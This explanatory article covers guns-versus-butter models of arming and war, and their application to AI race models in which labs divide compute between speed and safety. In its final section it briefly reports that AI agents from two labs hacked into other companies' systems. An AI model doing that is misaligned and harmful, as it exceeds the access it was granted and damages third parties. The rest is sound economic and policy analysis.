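# Guns Versus Butter: The Tradeoff Between Arming and Producing, and Its Use in AI Race Models

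## The basic tradeoff and the model of arming

Guns versus butter is the choice between spending resources on weapons and on things people want for their own sake. Textbooks use it as a first example of scarcity. Political scientists and economists who study conflict use it for a harder problem, in which two rivals who cannot make binding agreements each decide how much to arm, and each one's best choice depends on the other's. They use models of this problem to try to explain how much rivals arm, who gains, and when they fight. Researchers have recently applied the same mathematics to races between AI developers. In these models, "guns" means any resources that are used to gain or resist an advantage over a rival and that yield nothing to consume. "Butter" means whatever people value for its own sake, and the resources used to produce it.

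The phrase "guns versus butter" comes from politics. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, told a Berlin audience in January 1936 that Germany could do without butter but not without guns. In April 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower used the same tradeoff to argue against arming, calling every gun a theft from the hungry.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, and each can make either one gun or one tonne of butter in a year. If they all make butter, the country has 100 tonnes of butter and no guns. If 30 of them make guns instead, it has 30 guns and 70 tonnes of butter. The production frontier is the line through all these combinations, and it shows the most butter the country can make for each number of guns. The opportunity cost of a gun is the butter the country gives up to get it, which here is one tonne. Usually this cost rises as the country arms, because the workers who are worst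 at making butter switch to guns first and the best switch last. A country with unemployed workers is inside its frontier, and it can make more of both goods until those workers are employed.

Governments have usually paid for large military buildups by borrowing and raising taxes rather than by cutting social spending. Marzian and Trebesch (2026), in *Guns and Butter*, studied the budgets of 20 central governments from 1870 to 2022 and found little evidence of social spending cuts across 114 large buildups, though taxes stayed high for 15 years or more. *Defense Spending* (2026), a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, examined 215 buildups since 1946. On average, military spending rose by about 2.7 percentage points of GDP, larger deficits covered roughly two-thirds of the increase, and social spending held up. But in about a quarter of the buildups,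 governments paid mainly by cutting elsewhere, and civilian spending (excluding interest on debt) fell by more than a fifth in real terms within three years. Real social spending also fell in wartime buildups, however governments paid for them. A buildup can increase what an economy produces by employing idle workers and factories, or by funding military research that pushes the whole production frontier outward. The IMF found some support for this in peacetime, when private consumption rose by roughly 3 percent within three years of a buildup's start. Productivity rose too, but the early gain is not statistically significant after controlling for how fully factories were running, which suggests that it came more from using idle capacity than from new technology. The tradeoff is therefore weaker and slower than a simple production frontier suggests, but it remains, because later taxpayers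 still owe the debt and the idle workers could have made something other than arms.

### Adding a rival

The frontier shows which combinations of guns and butter a country can produce, but not why it would want guns. The usual reason is that another country has them or might have them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard model of this situation. The model assumes anarchy, meaning that no authority above the parties can enforce agreements. Two rivals can sign a treaty to disarm, but they have to enforce it themselves, ultimately by threatening force, so a treaty that eliminated their arms would also eliminate their means of enforcing it.

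Solving the model means finding an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for both sides, as the first worked case below shows.

It also needs a rule that turns guns into victories. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. In the most common version, the ratio form, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m),

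where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a lead in guns raises the chance of winning. (Garfinkel and Skaperdas call it effectiveness.) Equal guns always give even odds. If side 1 has twice as many guns as side 2, it wins two times in three when m = 1, four times in five when m = 2, and eight times in nine when m = 3. One way to think about m is as the absence of luck: the lower it is, the more often the worse-armed side wins anyway.

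Under the ratio form, a side with no guns loses everything to a rival with even one. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares this with a difference form, p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁))), in which the odds depend on the gap between the two arsenals. An unarmed side then keeps some chance of winning, and total disarmament can be an equilibrium if the constant k, which has the same role as m, is low enough. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist and a principal founder of this field, thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited wars with places to hide, poor information and victors who tire. The conclusion that both sides must arm therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

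### The model and its equilibrium

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo described a model of producing versus grabbing in 1954, but almost nobody noticed it. In the late 1980s, Hirshleifer developed the version that later writers use.

Each of two sides has R units of a resource, which one can think of as labour and land together. Side 1 puts G₁ units into guns and the remaining R − G₁ into production, where each unit yields one unit of butter. Side 2 makes the same choice at the same time. All the butter goes into a common pool of 2R − G₁ − G₂, and the winner of the contest takes the whole pool. Side 1 therefore expects

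V₁ = p₁ × (2R − G₁ − G₂).

The common pool is a blunt way of assuming that nobody's property is safe. The model does not require actual war. If both sides are risk-neutral, p₁ can equally be the share of the pool that side 1 gets when the two divide it under threat. Whether armed rivals divide the pool or fight over it is a separate question.

Suppose side 1 moves one more unit from production into guns. Its chance of winning, p₁, rises at a rate of m·G₁^(m−1)·G₂^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)², and its expected gain is that rate times the size of the pool. The pool also shrinks by one unit of butter. Side 1 bears this loss only if it wins, so its expected loss is p₁. It keeps arming until the expected gain and loss are equal.

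Because the sides are identical, both end up with the same number of guns, G. The rate above then shrinks to m/(4G), the pool is 2(R − G), and p₁ is one half. Setting benefit equal to cost gives

[m/(4G)] × 2(R − G) = 1/2,

which rearranges to m(R − G) = G, and so

G∗ = mR/(m + 1).

Each side then expects R/(m + 1) units of butter.

If each side has 100 units of resources and m = 1, both put 50 units into guns. The pool then holds 100 units of butter, and each side expects to get 50. Without arms, the pool would hold 200 units, and an even split would give each side 100. Arming uses up half of their combined resources and leaves the odds unchanged.

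The two sides don't disarm because, whenever they hold equal arsenals of fewer than 50 guns, each can gain by building more. If neither side had any guns, a side that made one would be certain to win and would take 199 units instead of 100. With 25 guns each, both sides would expect 75 units, but either could expect almost 84 by raising its own arsenal to about 46. At 50 guns each, neither side can gain by changing its arsenal alone. A side that went up to 75 would have a 60 percent chance at a pool of 75 units, worth 45, and a side that went down to 25 would have a one-in-three chance at a pool of 125, worth a little under 42. Both are less than the 50 units a side expects if it stays at 50 guns.

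The result is sensitive to decisiveness, m. With m = 0.5, each side devotes a third of its resources to arms and expects about 67 units. With m = 2, each devotes two-thirds and expects about 33. As of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any contest success function, which would be needed to set m for real conflicts. The model is therefore a better guide to whether arming rises or falls when conditions change than to the size of a defence budget.

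### Unequal rivals and the paradox of power

Surprisingly, a side with twice the resources of its rival can end up with the same number of guns and the same expected butter. Suppose one side has 150 units, the other has 75, and m is still 1. When the sides are equally productive, the formula for guns stays the same except that the average of the two resources, here 112.5, replaces R. Both sides therefore make 56.25 guns, and each wins half the time and expects 56.25 units of butter.

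A side's own wealth doesn't affect what it gains or loses by adding a gun. An extra gun improves either side's odds of winning the same pool of butter and removes one unit from that pool. The poor side therefore builds as many guns as the rich side, which takes three-quarters of its resources but only three-eighths of the rich side's. Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power and distinguished a strong form, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows. The paradox concerns relative position, and the poor side is still worse off than if each side could safely keep what it produced. In that case, the poor side would have 75 units and the rich side 150.

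When the sides differ in productivity, the more productive side arms less and is less likely to win. Suppose both sides again have 100 units of resource, but side 1 makes four units of butter from each unit while side 2 makes one. Side 1 then gives up four units of butter for each gun, and side 2 gives up one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the ratio of the two arsenals, G₂/G₁, equals the ratio of side 1's productivity to side 2's, raised to the power 1/(m + 1). Here that is the square root of four, or two. Side 2 makes about 83 guns and side 1 about 42, so side 1 wins only a third of the time. The pool holds 250 units of butter, of which side 1 expects about 83 and side 2 about 167.

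Side 2 expects about 167 units, more than the 100 it could have produced in complete safety. Side 1 expects about 83, though it could have produced 400 in safety. This weakens the incentive to become more productive. If side 1 had stayed at its rival's level of productivity, the pool would have held 100 units and each side would have expected 50. Becoming four times as productive adds 150 units to the pool, but side 1 expects to get only about 33 of them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in much of human history, in which the people with the highest living standards were kings, lords and knights, who specialised in violence or commanded those who did.

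These results depend on some conditions, the simplest being that the poorer side has enough resources to keep up in arming. With equal productivity, the strong form of the paradox requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side has, or a third when m = 1. If the poorer side has 30 units instead of 75, and the richer side has 150, the poorer side puts all 30 into guns. The richer side responds with about 43 and wins 59 percent of the time. The weak form still holds, because 59 percent is less than the richer side's 83 percent share of the initial resources.

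The more decisive the contest, the more resources the poorer side needs to match its rival's guns and still produce butter. At m = 2 it needs more than half of its rival's resources, so the rivals with 150 and 75 units are already at the limit. At m = 6 the poorer side puts all its resources into guns, while the richer side makes about 90 guns, and that modest lead gives it a three-in-four chance of winning. The richer side started with two-thirds of the resources and now expects three-quarters of the butter, so its relative advantage has grown, as common sense would suggest.

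The paradox also fails when inputs are complementary. In the cases above, a unit of butter adds the same amount to the pool whoever makes it. But if production needs something from both sides, as a harvest needs both land and labour, the poorer side's contribution is the scarce input. Each unit it diverts to guns then reduces output by more than a unit diverted by the rich side, so the rich side tends to win more often. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, risk aversion also removes the strong form of the paradox. In practice most rivals dislike risk and many depend on each other's products, so exact equality looks like a special case. The weaker claim, that poorer sides devote a larger share of their resources to the struggle, is more likely to hold outside the model.

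Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in the laboratory in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, running 24 experiments with 279 people, and found support for the paradox of power. Their later chapter, *The Paradox of Power* (2008), states the pattern that contenders who start out poorer fight harder, and the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough. The experiments are good evidence that the model's incentives can influence how real people behave, but much weaker evidence about states, because generals have to guess the contest success function that an experimenter can choose.

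*The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) changes the stakes so that only the attacker can take the other side's butter. In its model, if the attacker's budget is large enough for both guns and butter, the defender makes more guns than the attacker whenever the defender's guns cost less than three-quarters as much to make as the attacker's. An attacker with a small enough budget spends it all on guns, much as a bandit or a ransomware gang does.

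## When armed rivals settle and when they fight

Fighting destroys some of what the rivals are fighting over. If a war would ruin half of the butter, many ways of dividing the whole pool would give each side more than it can expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars keep happening despite such losses.

Armed rivals have other reasons to prefer a settlement, meaning a division they both accept instead of fighting. War is a gamble, and most people would take a guaranteed half over an even chance of everything or nothing. War can also divide resources inefficiently. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a victor who gains land but has too few people to work it, while refugees crowd onto the loser's remaining land. But either side can start a war alone, so a settlement needs the consent of both.

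### How guns set the terms

Rivals arm even when they settle. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the model, the two sides choose how many guns to build, then negotiate, and fight if the talks fail. Neither side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting, which depends on how many guns it has.

How much the sides arm depends on the rule they expect to use to divide the pool. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, decisiveness (m) is 1, and a war would destroy half of the butter.

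| What both sides expect | Guns per side | Butter produced | Butter each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 100, of which 50 survives | 25 |
| Division by chances of winning | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Equal split of what peace saves | about 33 | about 133 | about 67 |

If the sides divide the butter according to their chances of winning a war, they arm just as much as they would to fight one, because an extra gun raises a side's share by as much as it would raise its chance of winning. The settlement saves the 50 units that war would have destroyed, but not the resources that went into guns.

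Under the other rule, each side first gets what it could expect from fighting, and the two then split equally whatever peace has saved. If φ is the fraction of butter that would survive a war, side 1's share is

φp₁ + (1 − φ)/2.

With φ at one half, guns determine only half of the division, and the rest is an even split. A side with twice its rival's guns would get two-thirds of the butter under division by winning chances, but only 58 percent here. Guns are worth less, so both sides build fewer of them. When the sides are identical, the gain from another gun equals the loss at

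G = φmR/(φm + 1),

which is 33.3 in this case. If war would destroy nine-tenths of the butter, each side makes only about 9 guns and gets about 91 units of butter. The more destructive the war they avoid, the better off both sides are in peace.

The equal split is a reasonable guess at what rivals who don't mind risk would agree on, since it is the standard prediction of bargaining theory for them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe research that compared several division rules in a more complex setting and found the least arming under the rules that depended least on what each side could get by fighting. They take this as an argument for norms against making threats, though they don't expect norms to replace guns entirely.

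### Powell's model of deterrence

In the models so far, the rivals arm and bargain only once. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) studies two states that must keep making these choices indefinitely. Much of the later work on arming and war starts from this model.

The states take turns, and on each turn a state divides its resources between arms and things it values for their own sake, then decides whether to attack. In a peaceful equilibrium neither state ever attacks, because neither could do better by "breaking out", which means building up its forces to the best level for a war and then attacking.

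Powell found conditions that guarantee a peaceful equilibrium. He also showed that one pair of peaceful payoffs is better for both states than any other. If each state responds only to the current situation, only one peaceful equilibrium yields those payoffs, and in it each state keeps the smallest force that deters its rival.

Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, restated the model in a form that makes the problem easier to see. Give each of two identical, patient states an income of 1, and let each spend a share a of it on arms. Peace requires

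u(1 − a) ≥ p(1, a) × u(2β).

Here u is the value a state puts on income, β is the fraction of the two states' joint income that would survive a war, and p(1, a) is the chance that a state putting everything into arms defeats a rival that spends only a. The left side is the value of living in peace, and the right side is the value of breaking out, which brings the winner both incomes minus what the war destroys.

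More arms make an attack less likely to succeed, so the right side falls as a rises. But they also use up income, so the left side falls too. If both states arm lightly, each is tempted to attack, and if both arm heavily, peace is worth little to them. There may be no level in between at which they prefer peace, and then war is the only equilibrium.

Fearon plotted two cases in which war destroys 20 percent of joint income and m is 1. In one, the states are so averse to risk that doubling their income raises its value to them by only 23 percent. Solving the condition for that case shows that they can deter each other if each spends about 26 percent of its revenue on arms. In the other, doubling income raises its value by 41 percent, so no level of arms keeps the peace and the states fight at once. Peace is easier to sustain when states are more averse to risk, when war is more destructive,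 and when small armies can hold off large ones. The states can do without arms completely only if war would destroy at least half of their joint income, because otherwise either could gain by conquering an unarmed neighbour.

Large differences in size can also rule out peace. In one of Fearon's examples, a state with 95 percent of the resources would win a war about 81 percent of the time, and it prefers to eliminate its small rival rather than spend resources on deterring it.

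Anarchy alone doesn't make states arm in this model. Fearon considers two democracies whose citizens would give any people they conquered the same rights as themselves. Neither would gain from conquest, so both can remain unarmed even with no authority above them. Powell himself concluded that anarchy has little significance specific to international politics.

### Promises that rivals cannot keep

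Many explanations of war assume that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate them, so neither can simply believe what the other says. This is plausible at the start of a war but less so after years of fighting. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, cites Fearon's point that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of what the other can do.

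Powell therefore looked for reasons why fully informed rivals would fight. One reason he found is that they cannot commit to future divisions. His 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power* models a rising state and a declining one. Suppose they are dividing territory that yields 100 units a year, and each would lose the equivalent of 5 units a year by going to war. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war fought this year and a 50 percent chance of winning one fought next year.

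If the declining state fights now, it can expect 65 units a year, which is 70 percent of the territory's 100 units minus 5 lost to the war. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 45 units a year by fighting and so will accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 55. The rising state would promise it 65 a year to avoid a war, but will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Even if the rising state hands over all 100 units this year, the declining state still does better by fighting if it values a unit next year at more than about 78 percent of a unit today.

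For patient states, war follows when the odds shift in one period by more than the combined cost of fighting. In the example, the odds shift by 20 percentage points and the combined cost is 10 percent of the yield. If the odds shifted by only 5 points a year, the argument for war would not apply.

Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in two other situations. If striking first gives an advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If the thing in dispute is a source of strength, such as a hill that commands a border, a state that gives it up will be weaker in the next round of bargaining.

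It is less clear how many real wars this explains. Powell suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he also thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports an objection by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. A large build-up, such as a nuclear programme, takes years to produce usable weapons. If the stronger state can see the whole programme, it can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready, so the weaker state has no reason to start. On this view, a shift in power that a state chooses to bring about leads to war only if the state can hide at least part of its build-up.

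Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that these theories don't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The explanation is easy if the loser disappears, as it does in many of the models, but much harder if both states survive the war and still cannot trust each other.

### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell's 2006 article also describes a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may go to war if it expects that deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

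This example is much simpler than Powell's model. Two states each earn 100 units a year, and each must spend 20 of them on deterrence forever. In peace, each has 80 a year to consume. A war would give each an even chance of taking all future income, and the winner would never need arms again. If the war did no damage, each state could expect an average of 100 a year, half of their joint income of 200. If it permanently destroyed 10 percent of joint income, each could expect 90, and if it destroyed 30 percent, 70. States that don't mind risk therefore prefer war whenever it would destroy less than 20 percent of joint income, the share they spend on deterrence.

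Bargaining over income does not help here, because the waste is the spending on arms. Both states would gain by cutting their arms to 10 units each, but in this illustration each needs at least 20 to deter an attack.

Risk aversion makes a state much less willing to fight. Suppose a state values income by its square root, so that four times the income is worth only twice as much to it. Even if war destroyed nothing, the state would prefer a certain 80 units to an even chance of 200 or nothing, and it would choose to fight only if deterrence took more than half of its income. This may partly explain why, as Fearon remarked in 2008, scholars seldom name the burden of defence spending as a cause of war. He thought it might have been a cause in some cases, including the American war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

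### Whether a longer future favours peace

Caring more about the future can make war more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this with a model in which two rivals contest a resource in each of two periods. A war in the first period damages the resource in both periods, but it also eliminates the loser, so the winner doesn't need to arm in the second period. When m is 1 and the rivals value the second period as much as the first, they prefer war if it destroys less than 20 percent of the resource. If they value the second period half as much as the first, the threshold falls to about 14 percent. If they don't care about the second period at all, they never choose a destructive war.

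Patience matters in their model because the savings on arms come later. Patience makes no difference in the 100-and-20 illustration, where arms spending and the gains from war both continue at the same rate forever.

The opposite view comes from the study of repeated interaction, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace to Robert Axelrod's 1984 work. Rivals who meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating, and the threat of punishment matters more to those who care about the future. Patient rivals could then keep far fewer arms than they would in a single encounter. Adam and Sekeris (2010), in *Self-Containment*, mention a guns-and-butter model in which this threat keeps the peace with few or no weapons.

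But punishment works only if the victim survives to carry it out. Fearon points out in his 2008 paper that states in a model like Powell's have no threat worse than war. If a state does better by breaking out than by keeping the peace at every level of arms, no strategy of rewards and punishments can preserve peace. Powell adds that ordinary repeated games assume the situation never changes, so they leave out the sudden shifts in power that lead states to break promises.

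Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) combines the two views. In his model, states can use arms to deter attack, seize territory, and get their way on other disputed issues. Through repeated dealings they can cooperate to limit their arms, but only down to the level set by what he calls a war constraint, below which one of them would do better to attack. The cost of anarchy depends on how tight this constraint is. Arming to deter also makes a state less content with peace, because it has to pay for the arms. Its rival then has more to fear from it and arms more, which makes the rival less content as well. This can happen even when each state knows what the other wants, whereas the usual account of the security dilemma depends on uncertainty about that.

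Most of these models assume that each state can see its rival's arms before acting. Fearon notes that in a model by two other researchers, where states choose their arms simultaneously in each period, every equilibrium carries some chance of war. Most of the models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, but Adam and Sekeris put one official in charge of arming and another in charge of attacking. The second official will hesitate to attack if unsure how well armed the country is, so its rival can safely arm less. Using data for 1975 to 2001, Adam and Sekeris found that military disputes between two countries were 80 percent more likely if a military officer was head of state or defence minister in one of them, and 136 percent more likely if this was true in both. This pattern fits their theory, but countries in dangerous neighbourhoods may also be more inclined to put officers in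 charge.

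## AI race models: dividing resources between speed and safety

In models of AI races, speed corresponds to guns and safety to butter. Each lab divides its chips and researchers between speed, which means reaching more capable systems sooner, and safety, which means making a catastrophe less likely. Putting more into speed improves a lab's chance of beating its rivals, but if every lab speeds up equally, none gains on the others and all face more risk.

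A small example shows how close the two problems can be. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the papers discussed below. Each lab divides 100 units between speed and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total speed. Everyone's chance of survival is the average share spent on safety, and a lab gets the prize only if it wins and everyone survives. With two labs, lab 1 gets the prize with probability

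[G₁/(G₁ + G₂)] × [(200 − G₁ − G₂)/200],

where G₁ and G₂ now stand for speed. Apart from the division by 200, this is the basic arming model with decisiveness (m) of 1, so it has the same equilibrium. Each lab puts 50 units into speed, the chance of survival is 50 percent, and each lab has a one-in-four chance of the prize.

Both labs would do better if they each limited speed to 10 units. The chance of survival would then be 90 percent, and each lab would have a 45 percent chance of the prize. But if one lab kept to 10 units, the other could do better still by raising its speed to about 35. That would give it a 60 percent chance of the prize, reduce everyone's chance of survival to 78 percent, and leave the restrained lab with a 17 percent chance of the prize.

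In a race among n labs, each lab puts (n − 1)/n of its resources into speed. With three labs, that share is two-thirds and the chance of survival falls to a third; with ten, the share is nine-tenths and the chance falls to a tenth. Each lab in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that speed benefits a lab only by helping it beat the others, and that a lab that loses the race doesn't care whether anyone survives. Published models change one or both of these assumptions.

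### How the number of competitors affects risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which each team is randomly given a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. How much a team minds losing depends on its "enmity" towards the others, which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Suppose capability also varies between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving the enmity removes the risk. Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk at full enmity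 rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the weaker a team knows it is, the more safety it gives up. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than skimping on safety, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of winning, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it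 arrives.

They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 10 to a firm if all goes well, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent. AGI is then worth minus 5 on average even to the winner. But a firm that stays out while two others race expects to lose 10. If it joins with an equal chance of winning and the risk doesn't change, it expects to lose about 8.3. Joining is better unless the firm's entry would push the risk above about 57 percent.

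When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the same critical number. Below it, the extra resources make a catastrophe less likely because firms can increase safety as well as speed, while above it they make one more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a crowded one. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this gives AI companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

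The effect of adding competitors depends on how a model represents the danger. Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), where a catastrophe follows if an unsafe activity passes some unknown threshold. In that model, going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but each further competitor makes the players less reckless. The claim that competitors will race despite a grave shared risk looks more robust, because it follows from models built in different ways. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, rivals choose when to deploy AGI, and because a catastrophe would hit all of them, its size does not affect when they deploy.

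### Gan's model of three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, three labs each put 45 percent into customers, 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

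Gan holds the safety share at 5 percent, so a lab that speeds up takes compute from its customers rather than from safety research. Speeding up can still reduce safety, because safety knowledge takes time to build. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level with dangerous systems in use. Delay therefore helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it. If labs learned nothing from safety research, they would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

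Gan decides who wins with the difference form of contest that Hirshleifer described in 1989, using arrival dates in place of guns. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive a lead is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. The odds don't change if every lab arrives a month sooner.

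A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain. With this shared hazard, and with each lab choosing its own research share, the race settles where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

On the left, V is the value of a month of delay, measured by how much one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff period). On the right, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much a lab loses by waiting a month for its payoff), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The rest is the business that each lab keeps even if it loses the race.

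The condition is easier to follow from one lab's point of view. Suppose one of three level labs considers arriving a month sooner.

- It gets its payoff a month earlier, which is worth r, or 0.25 percent of what it expects to earn.
- Its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan makes the prize three times as valuable as the business a lab keeps if it loses, so the better odds are worth another 2.5 percent.
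- Its speed adds to the hazard, but only a third of the industry's hazard comes from its own systems, so the added hazard is V/3.

The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the total gain of 2.75 percent, which happens when V is about 8.3 percent. In the formula for V, Nr contributes 0.75 percentage points and the contest term, κ(N − 1)π, contributes 7.5.

Under a common rule, all the labs move together, so no lab's odds of winning improve, and the calculation includes the whole hazard. Labs under the best common rule accept another month of delay whenever it cuts the hazard by at least r, or 0.25 percent. Racing labs accept the delay only if the cut is at least 33 times as large.

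### What the model finds

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
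| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an input, and the other rows are the model's results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into research, and chose κ to make that split an equilibrium.

Labs with a research share of 0.06 percent would still eventually do substantial research, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times the research compute a racing lab began with. It is hard to see who would pay for such growth if labs did almost no research for years. The version with at most 12 months of delay is closer to something a government might try, and it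 leaves the risk at 47 percent.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the other cause, which is that each lab counts only part of the hazard its own research adds. If speed no longer affected who wins the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. If the labs kept competing but each had to count all the hazard it adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

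One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to 0.06 percent, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is less hopeful than what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found about commitments, though the direction of the effect is the same. In Gan's model the effect can also reverse, with rivals speeding up in response to slight restraint if the prize is smaller.

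Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could then get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals, which the model omits, can also read what they publish.

Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety would lower the risk in a race only from 75 to 53.6 percent. This is partly because labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. Had they stayed at 50 percent, Gan's other figures imply a risk of about 46 percent, so the extra speed cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining risk exists because the labs were already going fast. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be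 4.1 percent.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent risk is a judgement, and the results depend on it. When Gan refits the model to a risk of 25 percent at full speed, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65 to 44 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because labs would go faster than the assumed pace even without a prize for speed. They want their payoff sooner and count only part of the hazard. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, so the comparison is loose, but if they are right, this model doesn't show that the contest drives the race.

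Two of the simplifications affect the comparison with guns and butter more directly. First, customer service has no value in the labs' payoffs, so a lab loses nothing by taking compute away from customers. Real labs depend on revenue from customers, which would probably keep their research shares well below the 95 percent in the table. Second, labs cannot choose how much to spend on safety. Gan fixes the share because labs would otherwise move their customers' compute, which earns them nothing, into safety. We can therefore learn a lot from the model about how fast labs go, but very little about how they would divide a budget between speed and safety research, which is the choice that the simple example and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

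Each lab also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, whereas firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can respond to each other as the race goes on. Finally, the best common rule maximizes the labs' payoffs and ignores what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It calls for each company to have internal controls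 on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

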